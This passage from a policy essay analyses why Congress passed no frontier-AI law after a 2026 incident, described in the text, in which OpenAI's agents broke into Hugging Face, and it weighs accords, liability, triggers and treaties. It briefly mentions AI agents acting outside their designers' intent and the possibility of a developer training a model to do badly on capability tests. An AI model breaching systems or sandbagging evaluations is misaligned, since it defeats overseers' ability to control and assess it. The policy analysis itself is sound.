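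Many campaigners opposed giving up state laws, even temporarily, in exchange for weak federal rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and others. Their minimum terms for a federal law were that the government write binding safety standards, that independent auditors examine models whether or not companies agreed, and that states remain free to set stricter rules (ARI, 2026). Cantwell likewise opposed overriding state laws in favour of a weak national standard.

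The groups were protecting existing state laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Lehane wanted Congress to accept an imperfect bill while it could, but for the groups such a bill might be worse than none, because it could leave developers with fewer duties than before. The groups' position was reasonable, but it also made a quick agreement harder.

By 16 September Everett and Gold considered the window before the election "essentially shut". Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent that day for his kill switch bill, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably afterwards. Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that talks on the Thune bill were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election.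 Cruz said the parties had not agreed on the bill and that he was frustrated.

### The accord of 29 September

Later that day Trump and Johnson met technology executives at the White House, and Trump announced a voluntary accord. He signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signers concentrated on four steps. Among other things, companies would set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess whether they worked, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

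The AI accord's design resembles that of Sarbanes–Oxley, which also relies on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. But in 2002 Congress created a regulator for the auditors and allowed prison sentences for executives who falsely certified their accounts. Trump called the accord "morally binding", said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole effort. Even the guidelines that followed the Asilomar conference had more force for most researchers, because NIH could withdraw their grants.

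Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying on self-policing and expected incidents like the July break-in to have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

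The Senate remained alarmed after the accord. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI the next day. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Sam Altman declined to attend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators of past incidents: "These are our warning shots." He also warned that laboratories could fully automate AI research within two years.

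Senators drew different conclusions from the same testimony. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but warned that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared her worry about competition. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China would leave AI unrestrained. He asked why China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its tightly controlled economy.

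Hawley suggested making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, an injured person need not prove that the developer was careless. Congress could pass such a rule without deciding who should test models, a question that had held up the Thune bill. But liability works mainly through lawsuits after the harm, and it offers little protection against a disaster so large that the company could not pay for it.

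### Did the accord replace a law?

The accord did not cause the Senate standstill, which Everett and Gold had already reported before dawn that morning. But the expectation of a voluntary arrangement may have contributed. At a press conference two weeks earlier, Johnson had said that companies could police themselves and announced that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Republicans who preferred to wait could reasonably expect the president to offer something soon.

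Johnson came close to treating the companies' promises as a reason to wait, but he had opposed regulation before the accord existed. The Thune bill's sponsors blamed their own disagreement. Around the beginning of October, Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic AI risks and a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither would have made these proposals if they thought the accord had settled the matter.

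The signers left room for legislation by writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". California had done this with SB 53, which made companies' existing safety frameworks compulsory. But that wording does not commit anyone to legislation, and Trump said a few hours before the signing that he would never stifle the technology's growth.

The accord most likely helped delay a law by giving Republicans an answer to voters' worries until the election, but it did not replace a law that was about to pass. It could still replace one in 2027 if Trump cites it as a reason to veto a bill, or it could supply auditing provisions that both parties accept.

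### The midterms and the plans for 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January. According to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal, Trahan plans to require independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. That would go well beyond the published frameworks in the bill she wrote with Obernolte. She also wants to make clear that companies are responsible when their AI systems act harmfully. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI.

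Even before any bill passes, control of committees will let Democrats decide which bills get a hearing and compel executives to testify. The power to compel testimony matters because Altman refused in September, and Casar has already called for testimony under oath. In October, Democratic leaders of House committees asked five companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had acted in ways the designers did not intend. Senator Andy Kim had worried at the September hearing that companies might never disclose many such incidents. These inquiries could keep attention on the problem even without another public break-in.

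On 20 November the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress. In September, Lieu had privately suggested that the House form a bipartisan select committee, which is a committee Congress creates for a single subject. In Baumgartner and Jones's account, moving an issue to a new committee can break the hold of those who made the old policy. A new committee could also take time, because its members would have to learn the subject and agree with the standing committees on who may write the bill. Schumer's 2023 forums ended with a report and no specific legislation.

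Democrats had turned their attention to January while the old Congress was still sitting. Cruz had suggested in September that his committee might take up the Thune bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks after an election when departing members can still vote. The election result gave Republicans a reason to act then, while they were still in a strong position to influence preemption, but Democrats could expect to write a stronger bill if they waited a few weeks.

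Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to reach him. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. He suggests that Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass each year, or that a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition. The first route would make a veto harder for Trump, but the rules might get less scrutiny, as happened when Congress deregulated derivatives in a 2000 spending bill.

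Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because traders feared that Congress would slow AI development. In 2002, falling share prices pushed legislators towards a law because investors were losing money to fraud. But if share prices fall in 2027 because investors expect regulation, Trump and the industry will have an argument against regulating.

### Which stream was missing?

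The Senate's problem stream was ready in September by the criteria of Herweg and her co-authors, as members of both parties investigated OpenAI, promoted bills and held a hearing. Urgency clearly added to attention that was already growing before the alarm. The Frontier Act existed by June, and Cruz had scheduled a markup before August, but Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after the researchers' warnings, and Hawley named those warnings as a reason for his inquiry.

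The policy stream was only partly ready. Congress had more finished proposals on frontier models than in 2023, but none had general support, which Kingdon gives as one reason a policy window closes. The senators with the best chance of passing a bill had not agreed on a text. Paul Sarbanes, by contrast, had finished his bill and won over a leading Republican before the WorldCom scandal broke.

The politics stream was the weakest. Thune was in a good position to build a majority in the Senate but sounded doubtful, telling reporters "we'll see" if the bill "gets any traction". Johnson, who controlled what reached the House floor, opposed new rules, as did the president. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill already had a text and sponsors from both parties but could not get a vote either, which suggests that finishing the Thune bill would not have been enough to get it a vote.

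An agreed bill might still have changed the politics. In 2002 House Republicans accepted the Senate's stricter accounting bill after it had passed and they could no longer avoid the issue. If the Senate had passed an AI bill by a wide margin in September 2026, Johnson would have had to explain to voters why he was blocking it. The delay over the text meant he didn't have to. Both the policy and political streams were therefore missing in September, and the lack of an agreed bill made political support harder to build.

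The November elections changed the politics stream in Congress, but the president remains in office. They changed the policy stream less, because Democrats still have to choose among independent testing, liability, a new agency and a power to block models. The problem Congress tries to solve may also change. Schumer, who expects to become majority leader, named protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres as a priority for 2027. A law on electricity bills could satisfy many voters who are angry about AI without requiring any developer to make its models safer.

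The alarm had produced no federal statute on frontier models by the time Democrats began planning for January, so we can make only a limited assessment, based on the drafts and the accord. The Thune bill would have given officials the strongest power of any bill backed by leaders of both parties, but it targeted a model's release, and the July failure occurred during testing. The accord reaches further into companies' internal work, where that failure happened, but the companies choose their own controls and face no legal penalty if the auditors find those controls inadequate.

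## Preparing rules before the next alarm

The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was a warning, but Congress passed no law on frontier models. Some advocates of binding rules expect a worse incident to lead to one. Others think it is a mistake to wait for such an incident, because people may draw the wrong lesson from it or because the rules need to be ready beforehand. Critics of strict AI laws worry more about what governments might do in a panic.

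### The case against counting on a shock

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht argues that AI could change society without producing the kind of event advocates are waiting for. Safeguards may stop amateurs, so the first people to cause visible harm could be well-funded, determined attackers, and the first incident would already be a disaster. Job losses may build up through slightly fewer openings each year, with no single month bad enough to make headlines. He also thinks near misses have almost no political effect, because very few make national headlines.

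The July break-in partly contradicts him, because it helped move frontier AI up the Senate's agenda even though it injured nobody. It did not lead to a statute, though, so he may still be right that near misses rarely change laws.

People might learn little about AI even from a real disaster. After a large cyberattack, the public would notice the power cuts immediately, but investigators might need months to find out that an AI model had helped the attackers. By then the legislature might have tightened security rules for power companies and turned to other issues. Leicht therefore wants policy organisations to get much faster at tracing harm to AI. The July break-in supports his advice, since the public learned what the agents had done largely because OpenAI disclosed it. With a legal duty to report incidents, the public would depend less on companies' willingness to disclose them.

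The first shock may also draw attention to a different problem. A fake video that caused a stock market panic might lead to rules for social media platforms, and a wave of layoffs would bring unions and employers into the debate instead of specialists in frontier models. Leicht expects the first shock to matter most, because politicians choose their positions then and defend them afterwards. He advises groups working on frontier AI to ally with unions and with critics of AI's present harms before that shock.

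His advice about allies is sensible, but later shocks can matter more than he suggests. Enron's collapse led to a mild House bill, and the stricter Senate bill passed only after WorldCom's false accounts were exposed. ChatGPT's release led to no federal law on frontier models, but members of Congress had more finished proposals when the next alarm came.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to relying on a warning shot, a disaster that would alert people to the danger. They think it callous to hope for the kind of disaster they are trying to prevent, and they doubt that it would work. Suppose an AI system in charge of intensive-care equipment killed several thousand patients. Hospitals would report the deaths separately, and one might blame a power failure while another blamed a software update. Many people would have settled on an explanation before investigators found the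 common cause. On this view, people recognize an event as a warning only if they already understand what it would mean, so campaigners should be explaining the danger now.

Critics of the cavalry argument reply that timing still matters, because an organisation that expects short bursts of attention should hold money and staff in reserve for them, while one that expects slow persuasion should spend steadily. Others value accidents mainly for what engineers can learn from them, as with plane crashes.

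A more optimistic reply is that governments could regulate AI without a disaster happening first. In other fields, politicians can usually wait for deaths before acting because they are not in danger themselves, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Governments also recognized how powerful nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one. That example is only partly encouraging, because the governments that took the forecast most seriously tried to build the bomb before anyone else did.

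The cavalry argument is right about preparation but probably overstates how many people must understand a danger beforehand. Few Americans knew much about drug law when the elixir deaths occurred in 1937, but it was enough that the head of the FDA and a few legislators did.

### Drafts and relationships before a crisis

Both American drug laws grew out of bills that predated the disaster. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the newsletter writer gabsherm finds the same pattern in more recent laws. Congress negotiated the 2008 bank rescue largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A federal commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the public learned that hackers had entered government networks through SolarWinds software. Congress drew heavily on those recommendations for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.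 After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks.

All three laws came from people with connections inside government, which is discouraging for outside advocates. gabsherm suggests that they get to know the congressional staff who draft bills and that they circulate proposals short enough to serve as a starting point for negotiation. Industry is far ahead, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

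The three examples show that prepared drafts can shape a crisis law, but a law passed in all three, so we can't use them to estimate how often prepared drafts fail. Prepared drafts did fail in September 2026, when several published bills on frontier models never got a vote. Preparation also doesn't make a law good. Critics of the PATRIOT Act have long complained that officials used the attacks to obtain powers they already wanted. Having drafts ready helps whoever wrote them, which in AI policy may well be the companies.

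### How much evidence a law needs

Opponents of early AI laws often say that legislators should wait for better evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this demand can be self-defeating. Companies decide what to disclose, so outsiders see only part of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Calls for more research can also be a delaying tactic, and the tobacco industry used them to hold off regulation.

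Their solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them assess risks and record the results. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require records immediately, because regulators can learn from them.

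Casper and colleagues list 15 policies of the second kind, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and incident reports. In February 2025 they credited the EU with nine in full and five in part, and the United States with only one in full, its AI safety institute. California's SB 53 has since made several of the 15 policies compulsory for large developers.

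They expect paperwork to change behaviour because courts and the public can examine it. A company that has recorded a danger and ignored it will struggle to defend itself if somebody sues. Without a duty to keep records, a company's lawyers may advise engineers not to put dangers in writing. This is plausible, but it needs a law that specifies what companies must record, whereas SB 53 lets each developer write its own standards.

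Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are much more sceptical of strict early rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI should be treated like earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread slowly through the economy. They say nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. They also argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they object only to overly aggressive safety laws such as SB 1047, not to laws on AI's present harms.

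Narayanan and Kapoor also expect nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, to fail in practice. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper. A society that relied on restricting access to a few models would be badly exposed if one leaked. They prefer resilience, improving society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, governments could help hospitals find flaws in their software and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

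The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, which they call "no regret" policies because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. Casper and his co-authors accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a ban. The two sides disagree mainly over whether officials should be able to block a model before it has harmed anyone. People's answers to that question don't depend only on how dangerous they think AI is. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct, because Western countries must not slow their defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

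*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes three marks of an extraordinary measure. It acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The letter that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 had all three. A statute that let officials block unsafe models would not bypass normal lawmaking, which is a good reason to prefer it to such a letter.

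Their test makes most sense when a criminal misuses somebody else's model. The result is different for the July break-in, in which OpenAI was running the agents itself and no outsider misused anything. A rule requiring developers to contain and monitor their own agents would restrict the party responsible for a kind of harm that has already happened. Congress could pass that rule without it counting as extraordinary under the test.

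Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience. Building it requires money from the legislature and cooperation among agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies, whereas a president can act alone against an AI company. They warn that governments that neglect this ordinary work may eventually have to take drastic measures. For advocates of binding rules, this warning is an argument for passing modest laws early.

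### When a disaster leads to a treaty

Comparisons of past crises suggest five conditions under which a warning shot produces an international agreement:

- A body with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together already exists.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments have political reasons to cooperate.
- A workable remedy is available.

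The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 met all five. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow admitted the accident. Within five months, governments agreed on two binding treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on sending help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which the Soviet Union already belonged, drafted them quickly.

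Other crises lacked one or more of the conditions. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and led to no treaty. The World Health Organization already existed when the Covid-19 pandemic began, but governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and the United States stayed out.

The five conditions are a useful checklist but a weak theory. They come from a handful of well-known cases, and with five to choose from, an analyst can nearly always find one that was missing. At least one isn't strictly necessary. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

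| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing body | IAEA, with nuclear experts and treaty drafters | A new UN dialogue and scientific panel |
| Clear cause | Fallout traced to one reactor | Clear for break-ins that developers disclosed, often unclear for attacks using AI |
| Harm across borders | Contamination in much of Europe | A shared risk, but no comparable shared disaster |
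| Political reasons to cooperate | Foreign pressure and a more open Soviet government | Some governments willing, the US president dismissive |
| Workable remedy | Duties to notify and assist | Proposals for testing and reporting, no agreed risk limits |

Two international initiatives followed the alarm of September 2026. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting where participants agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The text remained open to new signatories (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*), and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

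Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, a promise directly relevant to the July break-in. Their promise on independent evaluation is much weaker, since they will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories merely recognise the value of better arrangements for sharing news of serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. It is voluntary, and governments would have to pass their own laws to enforce it.

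The second initiative came from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He wanted governments to take no more than a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. In September he had said that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

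The UN has some of the institutions it would need. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres points to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and to a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. But the dialogue first met only in July, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion of AI before. Their participation makes the dialogue more legitimate than a meeting of rich countries, but probably slower. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his proposal will lose its most prominent advocate about five weeks after he made it.

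Political agreement is further away. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) describes how Guterres and the US president disagreed about AI risk in September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports a split among companies too, with figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urging a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

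A comprehensive framework within a year therefore looks unlikely, but a narrow agreement might be possible. Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A duty to notify other countries of them would resemble the first Chernobyl treaty, and would not require governments to agree on which models are too dangerous to build.

Governments could also partly enforce the Paris Call without American support. Macron suggested requiring companies to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted to make buying a model conditional on having the power to cut it off in an emergency. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. A small country acting alone has little bargaining power over a frontier developer, so this approach would work best if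 large markets adopted the same conditions.

### Designing a law that may contain mistakes

Legislators who have to act quickly can most easily limit the damage from their own errors by starting with reporting duties. If the law covers the wrong companies, the main harm is unnecessary paperwork, as Casper and colleagues point out in defending thresholds based on computing power. But if the legislature stops there, officials may receive an alarming report and have no power to act on it, while voters assume that somebody has dealt with the problem.

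Legislators can also set the aims of a law and let an agency write and update the details. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can freeze categories too early in a fast-changing industry. An agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature can. But the agency may have too few staff, or leave an old threshold in place, as the European Commission has done. Lobbyists also get a second chance to influence the rules when fewer people are watching. A statute could reduce the reward for delay with a default rule that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline.

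A trigger is a provision that activates a duty when AI reaches a stated capability. For example, a legislature might decide now that if any model breaks into a well-defended network without human help in an official test, developers of similar models must pass an independent security audit before using them. People who think such a model is years away have little reason to oppose the law, since they expect it to have no effect for now. People who think it is close get a binding rule without waiting for another chance to pass one.

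A good trigger is hard to write. The test may measure the wrong ability, or a developer may train its model to do badly on it. If testing happens only before release, the trigger may come too late for a model the developer already uses internally. Opponents can also try to repeal the duty when they expect it to take effect soon. Official tests at several stages of development would help with the first three problems, but only continued political support can prevent repeal.

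Lawmakers can also write a review or an expiry date into a law. Romano and Coffee disagree about whether expiry dates correct bad financial laws or help the industry escape good ones. An AI law that expires after three years could lapse just as systems become much more dangerous. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force avoids this, though legislators can ignore its findings. The Montreal Protocol began with moderate limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, which governments tightened as evidence and substitutes improved. That is a promising model for AI, provided governments keep meeting to decide whether to tighten the rules.

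### An illustration of acting now or waiting

The choice between a flawed law now and a better one later depends partly on quantities that people can estimate separately. Acting now beats waiting when

*value of the flawed law + harm it prevents meanwhile > value of the better law × chance of passing it later.*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the better law would be worth 100 points. The flawed law would be worth 40 points over the same period, plus 10 points for the harm it would prevent before the better law could arrive. Acting now is then worth 50 points. Waiting is worth 100 points multiplied by the chance that the better law passes, so legislators should wait only if they think that chance is above 50 per cent.

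Acting now is less valuable because a flawed law may lock in errors, for example by protecting large companies from competition or by adopting a bad definition that nobody gets around to changing.

| Chance of passing the better law later | Value of waiting | No lock-in cost (acting worth 50) | Lock-in cost of 20 (acting worth 30) | Lock-in cost of 40 (acting worth 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | Act | Act | Act |
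| 20% | 20 | Act | Act | Wait |
| 40% | 40 | Act | Wait | Wait |
| 60% | 60 | Wait | Wait | Wait |

Much of the dispute over early AI laws is about how much harm they would do by locking in errors. Casper and his co-authors favour duties that would do little harm of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor think the harm would be large for licensing and other limits on who may have powerful models. Both views can be right, since they concern different laws. A mild reporting law worth 30 points with no locked-in errors scores the same in this calculation as a strict law worth 70 points that loses 40 to locked-in errors.

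A nearer danger usually strengthens the case for acting. If the harm prevented in the meantime rises from 10 points to 30, acting is worth 70 before subtracting any loss from lock-in, and waiting makes sense only if the better law has more than a 70 per cent chance of passing. There may also be fewer chances left to pass it. But mistakes in a law also matter more if it is in force during the most dangerous years.

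The simple formula assumes that the flawed law, once passed, will never be replaced. If legislators would still have a 20 per cent chance of replacing it with the better one, the value of acting now rises by 12 points, which is 20 per cent of the 60-point difference between the two laws. The value of waiting also rises if legislators could still pass the flawed law after failing to pass the better one. Legislators should also ask whether the later law would be better. California passed a weaker law a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047.

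Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to anyone who claimed to. The calculation still shows how confident a person must be to justify waiting. It also helps explain the September 2026 dispute over preemption. If a weak federal law that overrode state rules would have left the public less protected, its value was negative, and waiting was better even with no chance of a stronger law.
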